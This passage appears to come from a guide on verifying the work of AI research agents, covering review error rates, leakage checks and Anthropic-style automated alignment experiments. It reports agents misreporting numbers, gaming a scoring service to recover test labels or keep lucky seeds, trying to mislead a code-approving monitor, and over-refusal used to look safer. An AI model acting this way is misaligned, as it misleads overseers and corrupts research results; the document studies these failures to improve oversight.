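overlap = ∫ min(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) d*x*

where *f* and *g* are smoothed curves showing how often the agent gives each answer *x* on the real and the shuffled data. An overlap of 0 means that the two sets of answers are completely separate, and 1 means that they are identical. Rewolinski and colleagues require less than 0.2.

With answers in five groups instead of smooth curves, the calculation might look like this:

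| Answer | 0–20 | 20–40 | 40–60 | 60–80 | 80–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0% | 5% | 15% | 50% | 30% |
| Shuffled data | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Smaller of the two | 0% | 5% | 15% | 5% | 0% |

The average answer on the real data is about 71, so the agent easily passes the Yes check. But the bottom row adds up to 25%, an overlap of 0.25, so it fails the Overlap check. This means the agent gives too many similar answers when there is nothing to find.

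Rewolinski and colleagues applied both checks to GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 published datasets. The agent passed both on five datasets and failed both on five. On the remaining dataset, about schools, it passed only the Yes check, with an average answer of 55.8 and an overlap of 0.28. On a dataset about mortgages, its average answer was lower, at 53.5, but it passed both checks because the overlap was only 0.10. Someone who ran the agent once could have received a yes on any of the 11 datasets.

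When the agent found strong relationships in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the smallest *p*-value. Asking the agent how confident it was did not help much. A second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how often repeating the analysis would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

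The label-shuffling check for data leakage reruns the same program, while here the agent repeats the whole analysis, so the test also covers its choice of method and its interpretation of the result. But an agent can pass both checks and still be wrong. For example, if one department receives most of the complaints and also gets longer emails, email length will predict complaints without causing them, and the agent may give the same mistaken causal explanation every time.

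The full procedure takes 200 analyses, which is practical for a table of data but rarely for experiments that train large models. Most of the 11 classifications settled within five runs on the real data, although the three most ambiguous datasets needed far more. If an experiment is too large to repeat that often, a researcher could save the results, shuffle which score belongs to which method, and ask the agent to interpret both the real and the shuffled results. This would test only the agent's interpretation, but it needs no new training.

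### Checks before the report goes out

The safest way to get a number into a paper is to have a program copy it from the result file:

```python
# Wrong: the agent types the numbers from memory
text = "The new classifier averaged 90.9% over ten seeds."

# Right: the numbers come from the final runs
runs = [json.load(open(p)) for p in glob("final/new/seed_*/test.json")]
assert len(runs) == plan["final_seeds"]
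accuracy = mean(r["accuracy"] for r in runs)
text = f"The new classifier averaged {accuracy:.1f}% over {len(runs)} seeds."
```

The program takes the expected number of seeds from the plan, so it stops if a run is missing. The file path also shows which method, seed and dataset the number belongs to. In one case from Fei and colleagues, an agent wrote that removing half of a small network's connections had cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules. Its result file gave 1,191.4 for the pruned network, the same as for the full one. The agent had halved the figure while writing the report.

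A program cannot check the words around the numbers in the same way, so a reviewer still has to compare claims such as "both methods used the same schedule" with the code and logs.

Next, the agent should report what result it decided beforehand would change its conclusion, and check that the experiment could have produced that result. One agent in the same study claimed that the overlap between three research topics was an emerging field, not an established one. It would have dropped this claim only if more than half of the papers covered all three topics. The true share was about 0.67%, and the search terms were so narrow that the share could never have come close to half.

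If the agent's own review finds a serious flaw, the agent should have to repeat the experiment or change the claim. Fei and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could hold back the report until the agent has done one or the other, though they did not test this. Adding a sentence under "Limitations" should not be enough if the abstract stays the same.

Finally, a perfect match with a published result is a reason to look again. Suppose the true gain is exactly 28.8 points and the agent measures it with a standard error of 2 points. The chance that its result rounds to 28.8 is about

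0.1 × 1/(2√(2π)) ≈ 0.02

or 2%. An honest experiment can still match by luck, but a match is much more likely if the agent copied the number or adjusted its experiment until the number appeared. The quickest check is to search the code for the published value, which would have exposed the four temperatures at once. If that finds nothing, the agent should repeat the experiment on data it did not make.

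## Reviewing the work with models and people

Automatic checks catch the mistakes that somebody thought of in advance. A reviewer can notice others, but reviewers make mistakes too. How often they do depends on whether they have only the paper, also have the logs and code, or can rerun the code as well. It also depends on whether the reviewer is the model that did the work, another model or a person.

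### What a passed review is worth

Suppose agents hand in 100 results, and 30 of them are flawed. A reviewer flags 80% of the flawed results and, by mistake, 20% of the sound ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Sound | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Six of the 62 results that pass are flawed, or about 10%. The review has cut the risk from 30% to 10%, but it has also held up 14 sound results. In general, the share of flawed results among those that pass is

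*f*(1 − *d*) / [*f*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)]

where *f* is the share of flawed results before the review, *d* is the share of flawed results that the reviewer flags, and *a* is the share of sound results that the reviewer flags. If *d* and *a* are equal, the answer is simply *f*. A reviewer who flags 90% of the flawed results and 90% of the sound ones seems strict, but a pass from this reviewer means nothing.

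The answer also depends on how much of the incoming work is bad. About 84% of the agents' papers in *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity check. Given 100 papers with that failure rate, the reviewer in the example would pass about 30, and 17 of those would be flawed.

Repeated reviews make a flawed paper more likely to be accepted if it only has to pass one of them. Suppose each review independently has a 20% chance of missing the flaw. An agent that submits the same paper five times then has a 67% chance of passing at least one review.

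### The paper alone, or the logs and code too

Luo and colleagues measured both *d* and *a* for an AI reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used projects from the two automated research systems they had tested for leakage and other faults. For each of four faults, they collected 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. The reviewer saw either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

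| Fault | Caught, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

With only the paper, the reviewer was right 51.4% of the time, which is about chance, and it flagged projects without leakage more often than projects with it. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. The extra material helps with problems such as post-hoc selection, because a paper that reports the best of 20 runs may look exactly like one that reports the only run, while the logs contain all 20.

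The gap may be exaggerated for data leakage. The two systems had not leaked test data on their own, so Luo and colleagues planted leaks by editing the code and logs. If the paper stayed the same, nobody could have found the leak by reading it, whereas a real leak would tend to produce a suspiciously high score. However, the reviewer's instructions described the fault to look for, which made its job easier than an ordinary review. The model is also old, and the study cannot show whether the logs or the code helped more.

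People benefit from seeing the underlying data too. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) cites an examination of medical trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. The examination found flaws in 44% of the trials with individual patient data available and in 2% of those without. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but it seems unlikely that the trials without patient data were really so much better.

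### Fifteen reviews without an acceptance

In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, each agent could send its draft to a subagent that received only the finished PDF and a conference review form. The agents could also use three outside reviewing tools. The subagents never accepted a paper across 15 rounds of revision.

The agents' reviewers also named many of the faults that the human experts later found. The Personas agent's reviewer objected to the hand-picked traits and the word counts, as the grader David Africa later did. The TabPFN agent's reviewer pointed out that six failed signals do not rule out all others, which was also the main complaint of the other grader, Viet Nguyen.

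Both papers were bad, so the results don't show whether the AI reviewers can recognise good research. A program that printed "reject" every time would have had the same record. In terms of the formula, *d* was 100% and *a* is unknown. The reviewers would be excellent if they rejected only one good paper in ten, but their verdicts would be useless if they rejected every good paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish between these cases. The 15 rejections are also not 15 separate tests, since the drafts belonged to only two papers and kept the same basic faults.

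A better test would include some good papers on the same questions, perhaps the ones by the human researchers. The overlap with the experts' objections is somewhat stronger evidence than the verdicts, because a program that rejects every paper could not have produced it. But a reviewer that lists dozens of complaints will probably include some that the experts also raised.

The long lists also caused a problem because they mixed serious objections with many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. Even the serious objections mostly led the agents to add caveats, which disclosed weaknesses in the experiments but did not fix them. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for its honesty and its thorough account of its limitations, but gave it the lowest possible grade.

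One review did lead to a proper experiment, the equal comparison that overturned the Personas agent's main claim. It might help to ask a reviewer for the single objection that would invalidate the paper and for an experiment that could answer it, although Kirgis and colleagues did not test this.

The reviewers were also too lenient. They mostly gave a "weak reject", while the experts gave a reject and a strong reject. The most lenient outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended acceptance for early drafts. Both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports, although the other reviewers disagreed. Favoring the most positive of several reviews is a form of post-hoc selection. If four reviewers each have a 20% chance of passing a flawed paper, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one will pass it.

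### What 936 agents found in one another's work

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, posted them on a shared server and reviewed one another's work. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a research website, led the project with colleagues at MIT, Stanford, ETH Zurich and many other institutions. The people running the laboratories provided hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents used Claude models.

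Twenty of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own work before publishing it. They made 32 corrections in all, often within hours of announcing a result. Nobody knows how many errors remained, so the detection rate cannot be calculated from these corrections.

The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Other agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. A ledger like this should prevent most cases of the fault that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found, in which agents reported a real number from the wrong run. However, it cannot reveal mistakes made before the program saved the file. For example, if an email classifier was trained on its test emails, the file might contain an inflated accuracy of 94%, and an auditor who recomputes the accuracy from that file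 will also get 94%.

In the last week, one laboratory founded a journal whose AI referees produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Referees who saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. That result alone would have made them seem fairly good, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions openly discussed the limitation, and the referees could not tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one.

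When the referees stopped working because of a credit outage, the journal's editor, also an agent, read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it found a serious problem in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

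Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. The scripts overturned the headline conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major (49%) and 24 of the 120 they had called minor (20%). Major criticisms were therefore more likely to overturn the conclusion, but an author who received only the written reviews could not have known which ones would.

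Running code helped much less with interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect, a mistake that can occur even when the code is correct. In another case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors and described the result as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) overstates the evidence when it reports that the AI agents' research was more rigorous than human research. Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' studies with similar human preprints and scored the agents about two points higher for rigour on a ten-point scale. But the models read only the text, and in a separate check, all 21 text-only judging set-ups failed a simple test with scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first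 laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results.

The agents' lack of new methods is easier to verify. In the largest research area, on how models can keep learning without forgetting, 11% of the agents' studies proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 76% of human conference papers. The comparison favours the humans because the conferences had selected their papers, but the gap is very large.

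### Mistakes that survive the author's tests

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied what happens when nobody notices a mistake. They gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 real Python projects. In each chain, the agent had to build on the code it had left after the previous request. Hidden tests checked the code after each request, but the agent never saw the results.

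The agents completed about 95% of requests when they worked on the developers' code, but on average only 51% of their chains ended with code that passed all the hidden tests. A request failed about twice as often if the code it built on contained an unnoticed mistake. Agents did nearly as well on their own verified code as on the developers'.

An agent in a research loop bases each experiment on earlier code and results, so it would be useful for a second agent to review each step before the next one begins.

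Cuadron and Gupta collected 1,090 wrong pieces of code, 109 from each of ten models. They paired each one with correct code that the same model had written for the same request on another attempt. All ten models then reviewed all the code. The models could write and run their own tests but did not have the hidden tests.

On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were much stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Even the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in only 19% of pairs.

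Running tests rarely helped the reviewing models tell wrong code from correct code. In nearly every review, the model wrote tests that ran and exercised the code, but the tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of pairs, depending on the reviewer. The tests checked the behaviour that the reviewer expected, and the reviewer had often misunderstood or overlooked the same requirement as the code's author. In a separate experiment, four models wrote tests from the written request alone, and only 30% to 56% of the test sets accepted the developers' correct code.

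Models also judged their own code more leniently, although the files did not identify the author. The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code and 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. They also rejected less of their own correct code. Using a different model as the reviewer therefore removes some favouritism, but a stricter reviewer is not necessarily better at telling correct code from wrong code.

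Some of the wrong code may have been a reasonable answer to an unclear request. Language models wrote the requests from the developers' tests, and no person has reviewed the requests. Two models had earlier attempted each request without seeing the tests, and both failed on about a fifth of the requests. Models from three families had checked that the requests were clear enough, but those models may have missed the same ambiguities.

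### What an outside "that's wrong" can do

Cuadron and Gupta also tried telling the agent whenever the hidden tests failed and giving it one chance to repair the code, without saying what was wrong. This raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. But with the repairs, the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked before also rose by 3 to 9 points.

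When Cuadron and Gupta restarted an agent on the same code without the message, it did no better, so a second try alone does not explain the agents' improvement. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired 30% of the mistakes after one round of being told the code was wrong and between 54% and 59% after eight rounds, with little improvement after the fourth. Naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of saying only "wrong", so it helps if reviewers say what failed when they can.

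False alarms did little harm when Cuadron and Gupta rejected one in ten correct submissions at random. The share of completed chains fell by at most 2 percentage points, because the agent nearly always left the code working. False alarms may do more harm in research, where they can lead to another day of training or make the agent weaken a true claim.

### Why reviewers did well in one study and badly in the other

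Reviewers in both studies could examine and run code. Those in Maier's study did well, while those in Cuadron and Gupta's did hardly better than chance. The difference probably comes from what the reviewers could compare the code with.

An agent can check a number in a paper by comparing it with a result file, and it can check whether a program reads the answer key without knowing the right answers. The reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions* had only a written request to check the program against. They had to work out from it exactly how the program should behave in every case, which the program's author had just got wrong.

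Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers also had harder cases, because each piece of wrong code came from an agent that had tested its work and treated it as finished. Most of the obvious mistakes were therefore gone. By comparison, a script that replaces failed attempts with the correct answer is much easier to recognise once somebody opens the file.

The two studies also measured different things. Cuadron and Gupta measured both *d* and *a*, but neither can be calculated from Maier's results. Maier reports that the code-reading editor found three problems in three submissions, which is impressive, but not how many flaws it missed or how often it would have objected to sound code.

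Suppose again that 30% of results are flawed. The measured rates then give these values for a passed review:

| Reviewer | Flawed work flagged | Sound work flagged | Flawed share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, paper only | 47% | 44% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with logs and code | 78% | 30% | 12% |
| Agent journal's referees, text only | 69% | 63% | 26% |
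| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own tests | 60% | 58% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own tests | 23% | 8% | 26% |

The table does not rank the models, because each study used different flaws. The only reviewer that made a large difference had the code and logs and a description of the fault to look for. This suggests giving reviewers narrow questions they can answer from the files, such as "Can any test label reach the training step?" or "Which file contains each number in the abstract?", rather than "Is this experiment correct?" A reviewer that objects to something should write and run a script that shows the problem.

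For the same reason, an AI reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a new method works as intended, especially if the reviewer shares the author's assumptions. A person who knows the purpose of the experiment should decide what the code has to do and write at least the most important tests before seeing the agent's code.

### How reliable are people?

Human experts provided the most useful reviews in the shadow evaluations, but they had spent months on the same questions, which very few reviewers have done. Ordinary peer review is much less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. NeurIPS also does not expect its reviewers to check every line of a paper.

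As a result, mistakes often get through. In the ReproHum project, 20 laboratories repeat published human evaluations from language research, which are experiments where people rate texts written by computer systems. The project systematically selected six of these experiments from papers at leading venues between 2018 and 2022. Thomson and colleagues, who worked on the project, found flaws in all six.

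They list 12 flaws: four errors in reported results, three coding errors, three cases of wrongly excluded ratings or raters, one confusing form and one privacy problem. To keep the projects anonymous, they illustrate one of the coding errors with an invented program that counts mistakes in written basketball reports. In simplified form:

```python
# Wrong: a second mistake in the same sentence replaces the first
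mistakes[game][sentence] = kind

# Right: each mistake has its own entry
mistakes[game][sentence][position] = kind
```

The wrong version runs without errors and gives a believable count that is too low. In another project, a script loaded the output of system 2 twice and never loaded that of system 3. The researchers explained that they had introduced this mistake when documenting their commands and that it was not in the original experiment, so anyone who followed the published instructions would have run a different experiment.

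People can easily improve their results by excluding ratings. In an example based on a real case, four people rate a sentence 1, 1, 2 and 0. The researchers drop every rating that is further from the median than the typical deviation, which is 0.5 here, so only the two ratings of 1 remain and agreement is perfect. The usual rule allows three times that distance and would have kept all four ratings.

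Six experiments are too few to estimate how often human research goes wrong. Only 13% of the authors the project contacted were able and willing to provide the information needed for a repeat, and their work may be better or worse than average. The six experiments also can't be used to judge whether people make more mistakes than agents, because the studies of agents used different tasks and different definitions of a flaw. But human code has bugs too, so agents should not be held to a bug-free standard. Thomson and colleagues cite a textbook estimate of one to two defects per 100 lines in software without rigorous quality control. At that rate, a 600-line training script would contain six to twelve defects, although many of them would not affect the result.

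Better tools can prevent some of these mistakes. Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, attribute many of them to manual steps and recommend automating as much as is practical. Agents already automate most steps. This avoids manual errors, but a mistake in a script will affect every experiment that uses it.

People can also find many problems without reading every line. In *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, Reiter recommends spending an hour or two looking at some of the data, model outputs and evaluation results. One of Reiter's students did this before entering a competition, found that much of the training data made no sense and decided not to take part. Another student's simple model scored 100% on a difficult task, which Reiter took as a sign that the model had probably had access to the answers. ReproHum found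 one bug because two different systems had exactly the same score.

### Matching the check to the error

No single check catches every error, and some popular checks cannot catch certain errors. For example, rerunning a program with new seeds does not show whether it used the right data.

| Error | Cheapest check that catches it | Checks that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The program loads the wrong file or the same output twice | Look for identical scores and confirm that the inputs differ | Reading the paper, recomputing the score from saved results |
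| Made-up data replace the real data | Print the source, the row count and a few examples | New seeds, training on one small batch |
| The code carries out a different method | Find the code and a log entry for each sentence of the method | Reading the paper, checking that the code runs |
| Preparation steps use test labels | Shuffle the labels first, then rerun everything | New seeds, recomputing the score |
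| One column gives away the answer | Train on one feature at a time | Shuffling the labels, splitting the data first |
| The test is too small | Calculate its power before the run | Reviewing the code, recomputing the score |
| An ablation changes several things | Compare the two sets of settings line by line | More seeds, a fresh test set |
| The result is the best of many runs | Count the runs in the log, then retrain the winner with new seeds on fresh data | Reading the paper, repeating the winning run with its original seed |
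| The score rises but the output gets worse | Look at some outputs by hand | New seeds, fresh test data, preregistration |
| A number comes from the wrong run | Trace it to its file and check the method, seed and dataset | Searching all the files for the number |
| The conclusion goes beyond the evidence | Compare the abstract with the confidence intervals | Rerunning the code, adding a caveat further down |

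Most of these checks take minutes, and an agent can do many of them. Running them first lets a human reviewer concentrate on whether the question, the data and the conclusion make sense.

A laboratory can also measure how good its reviewers are by planting known errors in copies of sound projects, mixing these with unchanged copies, and counting the errors caught and the false alarms. A small trial gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 8 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is 44% to 97%. If the reviewer catches 80 of 100, it is 71% to 87%. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, because they include only errors that somebody thought of.

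## Delegating alignment research that can be scored

Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as people intend, including systems that are too capable for people to check easily. For example, they try to train models not to deceive their users, and then test whether the training worked.

Some problems in alignment research are *outcome-gradable*, meaning an automatic score can measure success. Anthropic has published two large experiments in which agents worked on such problems. The agents scored far higher than human researchers in both, although neither comparison was equal.

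### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully evaluate. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues proposed a way to study this problem now, called *weak-to-strong supervision*. A strong model learns from training examples labeled by a weaker model, which makes many mistakes. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI system.

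The student can outperform its teacher. Suppose the task is to pick the better of two chatbot answers, and the teacher gets 40% of the labels wrong. EleutherAI, a research group, explains that the labels fit the teacher's rules of thumb better than they fit the truth, but the student starts out with a bias toward the truth over those rules. The student may therefore learn what makes an answer good and not copy many of the teacher's mistakes. But if the teacher always picks the longer answer, the student may learn to do the same.

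The usual score is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, then the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

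Dividing by the gap also magnifies random error. On 1,000 test cases, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. With a gap of 20 points, that becomes a standard error of about 0.07 in the PGR.

### Nine agents against two researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), nine agents using Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train the student. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The student's main task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers.

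The agents shared their findings and code. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a scoring service, which returned the PGR. Each agent received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as trying interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

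The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23.

The agents had advantages over the researchers. They could invent new methods, while the researchers tuned published ones, and they spent much more time on the problem. If both researchers worked eight hours a day, their combined total was 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total.

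The agents could also use the scoring service as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge effectively turned the test set into a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore the best of many scores and probably too high. But luck cannot explain most of the difference. If the noise were as large as in the example above, the best of 1,000 equally good methods would gain only about 0.2 by chance.

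Some of the methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them in smaller steps, and scored 0.68. Another, which scored 0.78, prompted the untrained student in several ways for its own answers, estimated when the teacher tended to be wrong, and corrected the labels before training.

### New tasks and a production model

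Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct, tasks the agents had not used to develop the methods. They could adjust each method's settings but not the method itself.

The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it scored about twice as high as the best human-tuned method. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. This second method relied heavily on the student's judgement before training, which was much weaker for code. These results are better evidence than the original 0.97, because the researchers picked only two methods and tested them on new tasks.

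The method that corrected the teacher's labels was also tested on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues list its PGR as 0.78, well below the best.

They think the trial failed because the model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels, and they tried only one simple way of measuring those preferences. The trial shows that a high score on two small models does not guarantee a useful result elsewhere, but one trial like this cannot show that the method doesn't work at scale.

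### Unintended routes to a high score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- *Shortcuts in the data.* In the mathematics task, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so one agent ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. In the coding task, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same language model, and some models were right more often than others.
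- *Lucky seeds.* An agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score and used it to train the next one.
- *Test answers from the scoring service.* Agents used the scores they received to recover the correct labels of a few test cases they were unsure about.
- *Running the code.* Agents tested the programs they were supposed to judge, which revealed the right answers without any help from the teacher or the student.

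The last of these, though a good way to judge a program, does nothing to solve the problem the experiment is about. It depends on checking the answers, and the experiment is meant to imitate a situation in which nobody can reliably check them.

Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these routes, and the agents found new ones after the team tried to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still used the same tricks.

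Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. The team also ran the main search on the chat task because it was the hardest to game. But lucky seeds and recovered labels are still possible there, so the main result depends on the team having noticed any that occurred.

### Why tests on unfamiliar data missed some shortcuts

Researchers often check for shortcuts with an *out-of-distribution test*, which uses cases chosen to differ from the training data. Wen and colleagues had one for every task. The mathematics test used problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, and the code test used harder problems from the same collection as the training data. Some methods that exploited patterns in the data still passed these tests.

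This kind of test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the new cases. An agent can still run the programs when the programming problems are harder, and the most common answer can still be the right one in a harder competition.

The same could happen to the email classifier. Suppose the company's website adds the line "Sent from our complaints form" to most complaints. A classifier that relies on this line would do well on next year's emails, even if they were about different products. It would fail on transcripts of phone calls, which don't contain the line.

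The agents' scores also included the unfamiliar cases, so a random seed could win by happening to suit those cases too. Wen and colleagues recommend using several kinds of data during the search and testing the final methods on entirely new datasets.

### A second experiment with more safeguards

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment on ten kinds of unwanted behaviour. For each behaviour, five agents using Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model.

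Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

*c* = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

This is similar to the PGR, with a perfect score of 1 as the ceiling. The agents tried to raise the *geometric mean* of these shares, which for *n* benchmarks is

(*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

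A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks scores about 0.43. One that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 0.6. A method therefore has to make progress on every benchmark to score well.

For each new method, the procedure was:

1. The agent read a shared survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then chose a method.
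2. It wrote a short paper describing the method and the reasons for it. The system froze this paper before any results existed, so the agent could not change its explanation to fit them.
3. One AI monitor read the code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another rejected it if it differed from the paper. Any later change to the code needed new approval.
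4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scored the model. The agent knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw their test questions.

The separate program also ran a *capability check*, which rejected a method if it made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Each behaviour also had a benchmark that the agents never saw, so they could not optimise for it.

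The comparison of paper and code addresses the most common defect in *Into the Unknown*.

### Results on ten behaviours

| Behaviour | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the text it processes | 79% |
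| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
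| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

The percentages cannot be used to rank the behaviours by difficulty, because Chen and colleagues used different models and benchmarks for each behaviour. They also picked models with plenty of room to improve, so the results are weak evidence about models that already behave well. Each percentage is somewhat too high because it comes from the best of up to about 220 methods.

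The hidden benchmarks provide a check on this, and the top method beat the untrained model on them for all ten behaviours. However, some hidden benchmarks closely resembled the visible ones. For power seeking, the hidden test used other games from the same collection as the visible one.

Chen and colleagues then selected a leading method for each behaviour by its hidden score. These methods still helped when the team used them to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also improved nearly all the results in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the conversation. Petri was a proper final test because nobody had used it to choose the methods in this part of the study.

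### The cost to other abilities

The capability check could miss large losses. It rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 or 300 questions per test, this happens only if the score drops by more than about 11 to 13 points.

Instruction-following scores fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Every drop was small enough to pass the check. But if the training had no effect and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall in only about one in 1,000 experiments. The results are not fully independent, because several runs started from the same model, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. One version of the paper says the methods preserve general capability, while *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a retitled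 version, says they "largely" preserve it.

In a larger run, 12 agents spent a week training a model with 32 billion parameters, using Petri to score ten kinds of behaviour together. The easiest way to make the model look safer was to have it refuse more requests, including harmless ones, so Chen and colleagues rejected any model that refused significantly more harmless requests than before. This strict check changed the outcome, because the highest-scoring model, at 48.0 out of 100, failed it. The best accepted model scored 21.6 and only just passed.

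In both cases, the search seems to have reduced the measured ability by most of the amount the check allowed, and no check limits how much it can reduce an ability that nobody measures.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

To find out whether the agents needed several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues had a team of them optimise for only one prompt injection test. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%).

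In a repeat of the experiment on jailbreaks, three teams of eight agents worked separately, and each team optimised a different benchmark. All three teams improved their scores on their own benchmark, but the average change on the tests they had not used was close to zero. More attempts would not have solved this, since the teams had already proposed 1,188 methods.

### Attempts to cheat

After each run, an AI monitor read the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. It confirmed cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the monitor that approved the code. Some attempts fell into more than one group.

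Only the repeated submissions worked. One reached the top three for its behaviour, but none became a method that Chen and colleagues reported.

The true rate depends on how many attempts the monitor missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such plans in its reasoning, though future models may not. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

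### The comparison with 28 researchers

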